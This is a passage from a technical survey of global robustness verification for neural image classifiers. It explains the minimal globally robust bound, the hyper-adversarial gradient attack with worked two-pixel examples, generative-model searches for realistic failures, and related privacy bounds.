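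Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen acknowledge that their definition covers meaningless noise, but reply that restricting it would require a formal description of meaningful inputs, which generally does not exist, and that the full input space can serve as an over-approximation of the meaningful part. This argument works for upper bounds but not for lower bounds. If no non-robust input has a confidence above 20, then no realistic one does. But a non-robust input found by search, which always gives a lower bound on the worst case over the whole input space, gives one on the realistic worst case only if the input is itself realistic. For example, a search could find a non-robust noise image with a confidence of 18 even if no realistic non-robust input has a confidence above 6.

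### Confidence in noise

Networks are often confident about images unlike anything in their training data, which weakens a second reply, that a confidence threshold already removes much of the noise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that people could not recognize but that networks labelled with 99.99% confidence, including white noise labelled "lion".

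Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, explained part of this mathematically. A ReLU network is linear within each of a finite number of regions. Scaling up an input eventually moves it into an unbounded region, where the gaps between the class scores grow in proportion to the scaling factor. The softmax probability of the top class then approaches 100% for almost every direction. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values cannot exceed 1, so Hein et al. also measured confidence on valid images.

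The table gives the average softmax probability of the top class. For the last column, PGD changed each pixel of the noise images by up to 0.3 to raise that probability.

| Training | Dataset | Test images | Random noise | Optimized noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| With random noise | MNIST | 98.7% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
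| With random noise | CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 10.0% | 98.5% |
| With optimized noise | MNIST | 98.6% | 10.0% | 16.2% |
| With optimized noise | CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 10.0% | 11.2% |

A threshold would exclude most random noise on the ordinary MNIST network, but far less on the CIFAR-10 network. Optimized noise passes on both. It is also more relevant, because a search that maximizes confidence optimizes its inputs in much the same way. A softmax share of 99.95% implies a class confidence of at least 7.6, so such images would pass any threshold up to that value. How far their confidence exceeds 7.6 depends on the network.

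Training can remove much of this confidence. Hein and colleagues' networks learned to assign equal probability to all ten classes on noise, with little change in test error. On CIFAR-10, however, networks trained with random noise still gave optimized noise 98.5% confidence. Hu and colleagues' "meaningless" class was also trained on random noise, which may help explain why their searches so easily found noise that the network assigned to real classes.

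### Searching the outputs of a generative model

The search can also stay among realistic inputs from the start by using a generative model, which turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image that resembles its training data. The search changes the code instead of the pixels, so every image it tries comes from the model.

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, searched for pairs of latent codes within ε of each other whose images the classifier assigns to different classes. Both of their attacks, one random and one based on gradients, found such pairs for handwritten digits in under a minute. Because ε limits the distance between the codes, the two images can differ by more than ε, although similar codes usually give similar images.

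Dunn and colleagues changed the generator itself. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator is given an intended class, such as 4, and ordinary training teaches it to draw a convincing 4. Dunn and colleagues then continued training with an added loss, the target classifier's class confidence in the intended class. Lowering that confidence below zero makes the classifier mislabel the image. The two goals required nearly opposite changes to the generator, so the researchers started from a fully trained GAN and applied the added loss only at some training steps, chosen at random.

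The main target was an MNIST classifier proven to classify 94.2% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel. Human judges agreed with the intended digit for 80% of the generated images that the classifier got wrong. When judges had to pick the generated image out of ten, they missed it half the time, whereas they would miss a perfectly realistic image 90% of the time. On ImageNet photographs, further training of an existing GAN fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time within 40 steps. Forcing the classifier to choose a particular wrong class was harder, and a standard score of image quality typically fell from 70 to about 12.

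The classifier gets these images wrong, but it may still be robust at them. The additional loss also has much less effect once the answer is wrong, so the method does not search for the most confident error. To bound the worst case, a search would have to vary the latent code and a perturbation together and maximize the classifier's confidence on the unperturbed image. Any non-robust image it found would also give a valid lower bound for the whole input space, because generated images are part of that space.

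The result, however, depends on the generator. If it never produces a 7 with a crossbar, the search misses every failure on such digits, and if it produces scribbles, the objection about noise applies again. Fijalkow and Gupta asked five people to judge 100 generated digits, and 96 were identifiable. They also trained two GANs on separate sets of about 17,000 images per digit and got nearly the same results from both. The kind of training data mattered more. One classifier was right on 99.76% of the test set and 99.15% of the images from an ordinary GAN, but only 93.16% of those from a GAN trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits.

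*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats the generator and the classifier as one long network and notes a further obstacle to proofs over the generator's outputs. The best generators usually end in S-shaped functions, but most verifiers expect piecewise-linear ones. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) avoids this with a piecewise-linear flow model, an invertible network that also assigns each image a probability density. The verifier examines only the most typical images, which together make up a share of the modelled distribution that the user chooses. In a search for images that a digit classifier labels 0 or 9 with low confidence, an unrestricted verifier returned meaningless noise, while the restricted one returned images from within the distribution. This approach still tests the worst case, but only over images that the flow model estimates to be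 typical.

### Inputs from a probabilistic program

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes meaningful inputs with a probabilistic program, a hierarchy of random choices that produces an example of a given class. Experts design the hierarchy, and its probabilities come from training examples. Li and colleagues used an existing program that draws handwritten characters in 50 classes, and tested a classifier that was highly accurate on such characters.

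Li and colleagues asked how often the classifier fails, not how confident it is when it does. For each character, the local risk is the share of its permitted variants that change the class. They estimated the proportion of characters whose local risk is at most a threshold t. Some of these risks are far too small to estimate by ordinary sampling, so the method keeps the variants that come closest to changing the class, creates more variants from them, and repeats until some do change it. They ran this slow procedure on 60 characters and used the results to calibrate a faster estimate for another 740.

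The local risk was at most 10⁻⁵ for about 95.0% of characters, at most 10⁻¹⁰ for 86.4%, and at most 10⁻¹⁵ for 73.5%. About one character in five therefore had a local risk between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁵. In practice, random noise would rarely or never hit failures this rare, though a gradient attack might still find them. Like the sampling methods of earlier years, this method gives a proportion but does not identify the most confident failure.

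The guarantee holds only for the characters the program draws. Li and colleagues assume an ideal program, whose characters stay well away from the true boundaries between classes. Handwriting suits this approach because people can describe how to draw a letter. Writing a program that covers everything a street camera might record would be much harder.

### Realistic searches in 2025 and 2026

Recent searches among realistic images mostly come from software testing, where the aim is to collect many varied failures. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) describes a search that evolves a population of latent codes for a GAN. Like the hyper-adversarial attack that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen introduced in 2024, it starts from many inputs and moves them all, but it considers only images the generator can produce. It accepts wrong answers and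 ambiguous ones, in which the two leading classes are almost tied. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that starts from existing images and moves their latent codes towards examples of other classes. In tests on ten networks, the method exposed more faults than comparable methods, and many of its images stayed close to their originals.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured what realism costs. They pulled each latent code w towards the average code w̄:

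w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ = 1 the code is unchanged, and smaller values give more typical images. On MNIST, human judges accepted 11 of 25 images as valid digits at ψ = 1 and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6, while a measure of variety among the accepted images fell from 0.194 to 0.152. On CIFAR-10, the share of valid images rose from 52% to 68%, and variety fell from 0.424 to 0.383. These percentages are rough because each setting had only about 25 images, but both datasets show the same trade-off. A search restricted to more typical images covers less of the input space and can miss unusual but real inputs.

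Merabishvili and colleagues looked for images near a decision boundary, where the leading classes have similar scores. Such images are useful for testing, but their class confidence is low by design, so they give only weak lower bounds on the confidence of the worst input.

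## 2024: the minimal globally robust bound and what one found input proves

The 2019 searches could move an input anywhere, but none looked for the most confident non-robust input. In an April 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Programming Languages*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen defined the quantity to compute as that input's confidence. Their definition applies to any perturbation with a stated range and treats each class separately.

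### Two problems with almost the same answer

Take a class c and a confidence level δ above zero. The classifier is globally robust for c at level δ if the following holds for every input x and every variant x′ that an allowed perturbation can produce from x:

if C(x, c) ≥ δ, then C(x′, c) > 0

The first part selects the inputs that the network assigns to c with enough confidence. The second part requires c to keep the highest score after the perturbation, so a tie counts as a change of class.

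Raising δ only removes inputs from consideration, so a classifier that is globally robust at one value of δ is also globally robust at every higher value. The minimal globally robust bound is the lowest δ at which the classifier is globally robust.

Problem 1: minimize δ, subject to: for every x and x′, if C(x, c) ≥ δ, then C(x′, c) > 0

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compare this with local robustness, where checking a given ε is easier than finding the largest safe ε. In the global case, checking even a single level is hard because the check covers a vast space of unknown inputs. The solvers they wanted to use cannot handle Problem 1 directly, since its condition ranges over infinitely many inputs, so they reformulated it as the opposite problem.

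Problem 2: maximize δ, subject to: for some x and x′, C(x, c) ≥ δ and C(x′, c) ≤ 0

The answer to Problem 2 is the maximal globally non-robust bound, which is the highest class confidence of any non-robust input in class c. One example is enough to satisfy the problem's condition, so a gradient search can work on this problem.

The two answers differ only by the numerical precision Δ, the smallest step between numbers that the computer can represent. To see why, let m be the answer to Problem 2.

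1. The conditions of the two problems are exact opposites. A rule that holds for every input fails as soon as one input breaks it, so at any level exactly one of the two conditions is true.
2. Some non-robust input has confidence m. It also satisfies the condition of Problem 2 at every lower level, so the classifier is not globally robust at m or at any level below it.
3. No non-robust input has a confidence above m, so the classifier is globally robust at every level above m.
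4. The lowest level above m is m + Δ, which is therefore the answer to Problem 1.

Problem 1 would have no answer with exact real numbers, because there is no smallest real number above m. If class c has no non-robust inputs, Problem 2 has no solution, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen set its answer to 0, and the answer to Problem 1 is then Δ.

The answer to Problem 2 can't exceed the highest confidence that the network gives class c for any input. It equals that confidence if the perturbation can set every pixel to any value, because it can then turn any image into an image of another class.

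*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) addresses the reverse of this problem. It fixes how strongly the network must classify an input and bounds the perturbation that all such inputs withstand. In the earlier example, where an input of brightness x scores x for "light" and 1 − x for "dark", fixing the shift at 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.1, and fixing the confidence at 0.1 gives a shift of 0.05. Athavale and colleagues fix the perturbation and require a minimum confidence, as the minimal globally robust bound does, but they measure confidence by the softmax probability of the top class.

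### An image with two pixels

Suppose a network classifies two-pixel images as "light" or "dark". The pixels have brightnesses a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the network's class confidence in "light" is 3a + 2b − 1. The perturbation blackens the first pixel, setting a to 0.

The blackened image has a confidence of 2b − 1 in "light", so the class changes exactly when b is at most 0.5. Problem 2 then maximizes 3a + 2b − 1 subject to b ≤ 0.5. The true bound is therefore 3, reached at a = 1 and b = 0.5, while the highest possible confidence is 4, at a = b = 1.

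The table shows what three fixed inputs reveal about this bound.

| a | b | Confidence before | Confidence after | Class | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 | −0.4 | changed | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.6 | unchanged | none |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | changed (tie) | 0.9 |

The best lower bound is 1.4, less than half the true value. The gap comes entirely from the choice of inputs. This perturbation has no adjustable strength, so running the network once on the blackened image shows whether an input is robust, and a stronger single-input attack would not improve the bound.

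The example also shows that a confidence threshold can reject answers that the perturbation cannot change. Every image with b above 0.5 stays "light" when the first pixel goes black, and these images make up half of all combinations of a and b. Only a sixth of them have a confidence above 3, so a user who trusted only answers above the bound would reject the other five sixths.

### What the found input proves

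Suppose a search returns an input with confidence d in class c, along with an allowed perturbation that changes its class. Then the classifier is not globally robust at any confidence level up to d, since robustness at those levels would rule out such a change. The input is no evidence either way about levels above d, because its confidence is too low for them to apply. In the two-pixel example, the input (0.6, 0.3) shows that the classifier is not globally robust at 0.5, 1 or 1.4, but the true bound could still be 1.4, 3 or 4.

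A search that finds no non-robust input leaves a lower bound of 0, which holds for every classifier.

A lower bound can show that a network is weak, but it can't guarantee that the network is safe. Suppose searches find lower bounds of 2 for one network and 9 for another version of it whose scores are on the same scale. The second network certainly fails at levels up to 9, but the first may fail at 15 on an input that the search missed. A user of the second network also can't rely on answers with a confidence above 9 without an upper bound. If a verifier proved an upper bound of 12, the network would be globally robust at every level above 12, and only the levels between 9 and 12 would remain undecided.

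The confidence in Problem 2 is the network's confidence on the input before perturbation. The perturbed input only has to be classified as something other than c, by any margin. Under L-infinity, as in the pairs of Hu and colleagues, the perturbation can be reversed, so the perturbed image is also non-robust. Its confidence is therefore a second lower bound, for the class the network now gives it. Occlusion does not give this second bound, because blackening a patch again does not restore the original image.

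The definition uses no true labels, so the network may have misclassified the unperturbed input. Suppose a network labels a picture of a 4 as a 9 with a confidence of 12, and slight brightening changes the label to 4. This corrects the mistake, but the picture still counts as non-robust and gives class 9 a lower bound of 12. The bound measures only how stable the network's labels are, so accuracy needs a separate test.

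### One target class at a time

Problem 2 counts a change to any other class, but some misclassifications matter more than others. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give the example of a designer who would tolerate a perturbed dog being classified as a cat but not as a truck. For a single target class t, the second part of the condition in Problem 2 becomes C(x′, t) > 0, so t must score strictly higher than every other class. In the two-pixel example with "dark" as the target, b must then be strictly below 0.5. The confidence can get as close to 3 as the computer's precision allows but cannot reach it.

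Every non-robust input changes to some particular class, so, apart from ties, the bound for a set of target classes is the highest of the bounds for the individual targets. The same rule applies to unfinished calculations that have only narrowed each bound to a range. If the bound for "truck" lies between 4 and 9 and the bound for "ship" between 6 and 7, the bound for the two together lies between 6 and 9. A lower bound for one target is also a lower bound for the whole set, but an upper bound for the set requires an upper bound for every target in it.

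The bounds for different targets can differ widely. On an MNIST network with 550 neurons, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen considered images that the network classifies as 5 and blackened a five-by-five square near the centre. The bound was 13 for a change to 0 and only 2 for a change to 4. This means that blackening the square can turn some image with a confidence close to 13 into a 0, but cannot turn any image with a confidence above 2 into a 4.

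They also mapped where the same network is weakest for images that it classifies as 0. For each four-by-four square of pixels, they computed the bound when an attacker can set the pixels in that square to any value. The network was more vulnerable near the centre, where the digit is. But when they counted a change to any of the other nine classes, altering a square in the background could also cause a misclassification.

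Widening the range of a perturbation can raise the bound but never lower it, because every non-robust input remains non-robust. So a lower bound for blackening a square is also a lower bound for setting its pixels to any value. The bounds Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen computed for these two perturbations are consistent with this.

### The link to output variation

Earlier definitions that covered all inputs limited how much the scores could change. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, used such a definition to avoid choosing a separate distance for each input, since an input deep inside a class should withstand larger changes than one near a boundary. The output variation that Wang and colleagues bounded is the smallest limit that holds for every input.

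A limit on how much allowed perturbations can change the network's scores gives an upper bound on the confidence of non-robust inputs, though it doesn't determine whether the class changes. Suppose no allowed perturbation changes any score by more than e, and the network assigns x to class c with confidence g.

1. Before the perturbation, the score of c is at least g higher than every other score.
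2. The perturbation lowers the score of c by at most e and raises any other score by at most e.
3. Afterwards, the score of c is still at least g − 2e higher than every other score.

If g is greater than 2e, this lead is positive and the class cannot change. Therefore:

maximal globally non-robust bound ≤ 2e

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a more detailed version for individual images. If a perturbation changes the class, then

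class confidence ≤ change in the winning score + largest change in any other score ≤ √2 · ‖Δz‖

where ‖Δz‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the scores. The result needs no assumption about the classifier. When neither change in the middle expression exceeds e, their sum is at most 2e, which is the inequality derived above.

The inequality implies that if output variation is proven to be at most B, no non-robust input has a confidence above 2B. Conversely, a non-robust input with a confidence of 9 proves that some score can move by at least 4.5.

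The tightness of the upper bound depends on how the network spreads its confidence over the scores. The table gives two sets of scores for the two-pixel classifier. Both produce the confidence 3a + 2b − 1, so they agree on every image's class and confidence.

| Score of "light" | Score of "dark" | Largest movement e | 2e | True bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + 2b | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 1.5a + b | 1 − 1.5a − b | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |

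For the first set, 2e is 6, which is useless because no image has a confidence above 4. For the second set, 2e is 3, which is exact. Kalita and Singh's first inequality gives the exact value of 3 for both sets, as 3 + 0 and 1.5 + 1.5, because it treats the movement of the winning score separately from the movement of the rival scores.

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) gives a reason why limits on score changes over the whole input space tend to be loose. An ideal robust classifier has nearly constant scores over large regions and switches sharply between them. The narrow transitions determine the global limit, so it is too loose for the rest of the space.

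Sharp transitions affect the minimal globally robust bound too. In the example with a single brightness, the bound for shifts of up to 0.05 is about 0.1, and the highest possible confidence is 1. If the scores are made steeper, so that confidence already reaches 1 at x = 0.51, the bound rises to 1, even though every input keeps its class and the same inputs are non-robust. A high bound shows that high confidence does not guarantee a stable answer, but non-robust inputs may still be rare and all lie close to a boundary.

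Kalita and Singh also use their inequality to choose a confidence threshold from a sample. They apply six mild changes, including a small rotation and a blur, to calibration images, which need no labels, and record the largest value of √2 · ‖Δz‖ for each image. With 999 calibration images and a tolerated failure rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest of these values. For a new image from the same distribution, the chance that its confidence exceeds the threshold and one of the six changes still alters its class is at most 1%. This limit held in all 84 runs, but it allows rare failures at any confidence, so it gives no upper bound on the worst case.

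### The same question about training data

A network's answers can reveal whether a particular person's record was in its training data, even to an attacker who sees nothing but the predicted labels. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*, address this with a system called LUCID. It keeps the input fixed and changes the network instead. LUCID trains one network on the full dataset and one more for each record, leaving out only that record. For each class c, it then looks for the highest β for which some input x satisfies both conditions:

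C(x, c) ≥ β in the full network, and C(x, c) ≤ 0 in at least one of the others

Any answer with confidence above this bound would be the same whichever single record was missing, so LUCID returns it unchanged. For other inputs, it picks the answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the chosen level of privacy. At the strictest setting, all classes are equally likely.

Privacy requires an upper bound. An input that changes class at a confidence of 0.3 proves that any threshold below 0.3 is unsafe, but a threshold of exactly 0.3 could still expose an input with a confidence of 0.5. LUCID gets its upper bound by merging many networks into a "hyper-network", whose weights are ranges that cover the weights of all the networks. The ranges also cover networks that nobody trained, so the bound can be too high but never too low. To tighten the bound, LUCID splits the networks into groups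 with similar weights and repeats the calculation. In an example with four networks, the first bound is 0.55. After the split, a group of three gives 0.21 and the remaining network gives 0.52. The exact answer is therefore 0.52, and LUCID doesn't have to analyse the three networks separately.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested LUCID on 11 two-class networks for tasks such as detecting spam accounts and predicting credit card defaults. The bounds ranged from 0.29 to 6.12. At the strictest setting, accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The largest drop, from 99.8% to 94.7%, was in a network that detects hidden cryptocurrency mining, which had bounds of 4.23 and 6.12. At looser settings, the average loss was 1.2 points, compared with 12.7 for two methods that add noise during training. However, those two methods give a stronger guarantee that covers any dataset.

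Running every input through all the networks identifies the affected inputs exactly. This lowered accuracy by only 0.12 points at the strictest setting, but each answer took 25 seconds on average, compared with 0.16 milliseconds for LUCID. LUCID loses more accuracy because its confidence threshold also randomizes answers that would have stayed the same whichever record was missing.

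## How the hyper-adversarial attack works

Solving Problem 2 means finding an input that the network classifies with high confidence and an allowed perturbation that changes its class. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen search for such inputs with the hyper-adversarial attack, which gives their verifier, VHAGaR, its first lower bound. The attack takes the network, a class c, a target class t, a perturbation with its range, and a dataset of images such as the training set. It chooses a large set of starting images, moves all of them by gradient steps, keeps those that end up non-robust, and returns the highest confidence among them. Each run handles one target class, so a ten-class network needs nine runs for each class c to cover every possible change of class.

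### Choosing the starting inputs

The first line of the program doubles the dataset by adding an equal number of random images, with pixels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It then computes every image's confidence in c and sorts the images by it. The second line keeps the images with positive confidence, which are those the network assigns to c. The third line takes M evenly spaced images from this shorter list to form the hyper-input. M was 10,000 in the experiments, so from a list of 50,000 the program would take every fifth image.

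The steps are even in rank rather than in confidence, so if 90% of the listed images have a confidence between 8 and 12, about 90% of the hyper-input will too. The remaining images still range from those that barely belong to the class to the most confident ones. The random images are included to broaden this range, since Hein and colleagues found that networks tend to be less confident about random noise than about pictures like their training data.

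If the network assigns M images or fewer to c, the program takes the M images with the highest confidence in c from the whole sorted list, including some that the network assigns to other classes. This may happen often. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images, about 6,000 for each digit, so a digit exceeds the limit of M = 10,000 only if the network also assigns it about 4,000 of the 60,000 random images. If the class had 6,500 images, the hyper-input would contain all of them and the 3,500 others with the next-highest confidence in c. Those 3,500 start with a negative confidence and have to move into class c before they can count.

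The wide spread of confidences matters because nobody knows the true bound beforehand. If the bound is 2 and every image starts with a confidence above 10, or the bound is 15 and every image starts near 1, all the confidences must change a lot to reach it. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that images starting close to the true bound converge sooner, and that the search may stop before the others get there. A hyper-input with many different confidences probably contains some images that start close to the bound, whatever it is.

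Random starting points alone would not give much variety in the network's output. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) compared two ways of choosing starting points for single-input attacks on a CIFAR-10 network trained to be robust. The network's score vectors were on average 0.38 apart with uniform random starts, and 6.41 apart when the attack first pushed the scores in a random direction. According to *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024), searching for varied outputs has become a promising line of work on single-input attacks, and one such method aims at a different wrong class on each restart. These methods all stay around one image, while the hyper-input contains different images. Its variety is only in the network's confidence in c, so two members with different confidences may still look much alike.

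### From the constraint to a loss

Write x_i for the current position of the i-th input and x_i′ for its perturbed copy. The search could start from this problem:

maximize C(x_1, c), …, C(x_M, c), subject to: C(x_i′, c) ≤ 0 for at least one i

PGD cannot solve this problem directly, because the problem has M separate objectives and a constraint that does not specify which input should satisfy it. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen change the problem in four steps.

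1. They add the M confidences together to get a single goal.
2. They require every input to be non-robust, where the original problem requires only one. Under the original constraint, one non-robust input with a confidence of 1 would be enough, and the other 9,999 could climb to any high confidence while remaining robust.
3. They turn the constraint into a penalty. The goal becomes Σ C(x_i, c) − Σ λ_i · C(x_i′, c), where the weight λ_i sets how much it costs when the perturbed copy of the i-th input stays in class c.
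4. They aim at the target class by replacing −C(x_i′, c) with C(x_i′, t), which is positive exactly when t wins. With only two classes, the two expressions are equal.

The stricter constraint in step 2 does not lower the best possible result, because every input may move anywhere in the input space. If a non-robust input with a confidence of 20 exists, all 10,000 inputs could in principle move to it.

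Adding the confidences together doesn't interfere with the search for any one input, because each input appears only in its own two terms and its gradient doesn't depend on the others. The attack therefore amounts to 10,000 separate searches run in parallel, and progress on one input doesn't help the others. The hyper-input contributes the number and spread of the starting points.

The perturbation amounts appear only in the second term, so their gradient pushes them towards values that make t the predicted class. An ordinary single-input attack does the same, except that here the image under attack changes too.

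### The adaptive weight and the cap

The loss that the program maximizes is

Σ [ C(x_i, c) + λ_i · min(C(x_i′, t), τ) ]

with the weight

λ_i = λ₀ · ‖∇C(x_i, c)‖ / ‖∇min(C(x_i′, t), τ) + κ‖

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input, ‖·‖ is its length, λ₀ is 1.01, and τ and κ are small positive constants.

A search that combines two terms can go in the wrong direction if their gradients differ greatly in length. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a classifier that takes a single number. The input is 0, the attacker may shift it by up to 2 either way, and the attack succeeds if the score of class 2 overtakes that of class 1. Moving left raises the score of class 2, while moving right lowers the score of class 1. The second effect is steeper at 0, so the combined gradient leads to +2, where the answer is still class 1, although the attack would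 have succeeded at −2. Ma and colleagues found that six of the 17 published defences they examined were susceptible to this problem. An attack that first followed each score separately lowered their measured robustness by over 2% more than the best existing single attack did.

The ratio in λ_i makes the two gradients contribute almost equally to the search. Suppose the gradient of the unperturbed confidence has length 100 and that of the perturbed copy has length 0.5. With a fixed weight of 1, the perturbed copy would have little effect on the search. With λ_i, the ratio is 200 and the weight is 202, so the second gradient's weighted length is 101, close to the first gradient's 100.

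The factor of 1.01 then gives slight priority to changing the class. If κ is negligible and the search takes a small step along the combined gradient, confidence in the target class rises on the perturbed copy whatever the angle between the two pushes. Confidence on the unperturbed input also rises, unless the pushes are more than about 172 degrees apart. If they are exactly opposite, 99% of the longer push cancels out and the rest goes towards changing the class. These properties hold only approximately if the search uses just the sign of each gradient component, as PGD does under L-infinity. Each confidence is itself a difference between two scores, like the one in Ma and colleagues' example, and the weight cannot correct an imbalance within that difference.

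The cap τ limits how far the search increases the lead of the target class t on the perturbed copy. Once t leads by τ, min(C(x_i′, t), τ) stays constant and its gradient is zero. The search then only raises confidence in c, until the lead of t drops below τ again. The input therefore settles where t leads by roughly τ, because a larger lead would lower confidence in c without increasing the capped term.

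The constant κ prevents division by zero above the cap. The weight can become very large there, but it multiplies a gradient of zero, so it doesn't affect the step.

### Two starting points on the two-pixel image

In the two-pixel example, the confidence in "light" is 3a + 2b − 1, the perturbation blackens the first pixel, and the true bound is 3. If the target is "dark", the confidence in "dark" on the blackened image is 1 − 2b.

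The gradient of the first confidence is (3, 2), with a length of 3.61. The gradient of the second is (0, −2), with a length of 2. The weight is then 1.01 · 3.61 / 2, or about 1.82, and the combined gradient has two possible values:

- "dark" leads by less than τ: (3, 2 − 1.82 · 2) = (3, −1.64)
- "dark" leads by τ or more: (3, 2)

So a always rises, and b moves towards (1 − τ)/2, the value at which "dark" wins by exactly τ. The table shows the path from each starting point for τ = 0.1, with PGD steps of 0.02 in the direction of each sign. The lead is the confidence in "dark" after blackening.

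| Step | First input (a, b) | Confidence in "light" | Lead of "dark" | Second input (a, b) | Confidence in "light" | Lead of "dark" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.30) | 1.40 | 0.40 | (0.90, 0.80) | 3.30 | −0.60 |
| 5 | (0.70, 0.40) | 1.90 | 0.20 | (1.00, 0.70) | 3.40 | −0.40 |
| 10 | (0.80, 0.46) | 2.32 | 0.08 | (1.00, 0.60) | 3.20 | −0.20 |
| 15 | (0.90, 0.44) | 2.58 | 0.12 | (1.00, 0.50) | 3.00 | 0 |
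| 20 | (1.00, 0.46) | 2.92 | 0.08 | (1.00, 0.44) | 2.88 | 0.12 |

The input (0.6, 0.3) is non-robust from the start, and the search more than doubles its confidence. No single-input attack can change the class of (0.9, 0.8), but the hyper-adversarial attack also lowers b, and the input becomes non-robust just after step 15.

Both end close to (1, 0.45), where the confidence is 2.9, or 3 − τ. With small enough steps, a smaller cap would bring the confidence closer to 3. Without a cap, the combined gradient would always be (3, −1.64), which would drive b down to 0 and leave a confidence of only 2. If the weight were fixed at 1 instead of adaptive, the two pushes on b would cancel exactly below the cap, and the second input would stop at (1, 0.8), where it would still be robust.

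### Keeping the successes

After the last step, the program keeps an input only if the network classifies it as c and its perturbed copy as t. Both confidences must be above zero, so a tie does not count. The program returns the highest confidence in c among the inputs that pass, together with hints for the exact solver. If none pass, it returns 0.

The program must test the inputs before picking the most confident one, or it could return a false lower bound. At step 5 in the table, for example, the second input has a confidence of 3.4, which is higher than the true bound, but it is still robust. At step 15, the second input has reached 3.0 but only ties, so the program would discard it and return 2.58 from the first input.

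Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate the attack on a tiny network that assigns four-by-four-pixel images to one of two classes, with a perturbation that blackens one corner pixel. The hyper-input contains six images with confidences of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. All six converge to a confidence of 2, which is the exact bound for this network, and the network assigns the perturbed copy of each to the other class. Four of the six lose confidence to reach the bound, and the images that start closest to it arrive first. In a larger network, the search can get stuck in far more places, so the inputs may settle at many different confidences.

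### Compared with a single-input attack

The hyper-adversarial attack takes the same kind of gradient steps as a single-input attack but differs in most other respects. The numbers below are for a hyper-input of 10,000 greyscale images, each 28 by 28 pixels.

| | Single-input attack | Hyper-adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | The perturbation | Every input and its perturbation |
| Where the input can go | Nowhere | Any valid image |
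| Objective | The perturbed copy changes class | The perturbed copy changes class and the unperturbed input is as confident as possible |
| Output | A perturbed copy of the given image | The confidence of the best non-robust input |
| Variables, L-infinity | 784 | 15.68 million |
| Variables, brightness | 1 | 7.85 million |
| Variables, one fixed occlusion | 0 | 7.84 million |
| Images run through the network per step | 1 | 20,000 |

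The last row overstates the difference in computation for anyone who wants a lower bound, because attacking one image is unlikely to give a good one. Attacking the same 10,000 images separately would take 10,000 network runs per step. Moving the inputs roughly doubles this, since the search must recompute the confidence of the unperturbed image whenever that image changes. VHAGaR runs the attack on graphics processors, which can handle many images at once, while ordinary processors prepare the problem for the exact solver. On Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's networks, which had at most 2,077 neurons, the attack and this preparation together took less than two minutes.

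Unlike the loss in Hu and colleagues' 2019 search, this loss includes the classifier's confidence on the unperturbed image, which Problem 2 maximizes.

### Local optima

Each of the 10,000 gradient searches can stop at a local peak of the loss. Mądry and colleagues found that searches from many random points within a small range of one image reached similar losses. Searches that can cross the whole input space can reach more peaks, so their final losses may differ much more.

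Tests on single images suggest that gradient attacks on small networks come close to the exact answer but do not always reach it. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compared a pool of seven attacks with exact calculations of the distance to the nearest decision boundary. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the pool overestimated this distance by 2.04% to 4.65% on average. The exact verifier introduced in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) found non-robust images that a strong gradient attack had missed. These results concern the smallest perturbation or the number of non-robust images, so the percentages do not apply to the highest confidence, and an attack that is accurate on average can still miss the one input that determines the bound.

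In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) suggest a way to test whether a single-input attack is stuck. They remove the limit on the perturbation, so that success is certainly possible, and check whether the attack still fails. A similar test would work for the hyper-adversarial attack. If the perturbation can set every pixel to any value, the true bound equals the highest confidence that the network gives class c for any input, which an exact solver can compute separately. A search that returned much less than this would be stuck. A search that passed the test could still fail with narrower perturbations, because they make the second term of the loss harder to satisfy.

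### Unhelpful gradients and lost successes

The adaptive weight is proportional to the length of the gradient of the unperturbed confidence, so it is zero when that gradient is zero. This can happen in a ReLU network if every neuron that connects the pixels to the relevant scores is inactive. The input then stops moving, even if the gradient of its perturbed copy points towards a success. If instead the perturbed copy has a zero gradient while t does not yet have the highest score, only the push towards higher confidence remains. The input may then move to a point where the prediction is very confident and entirely robust.

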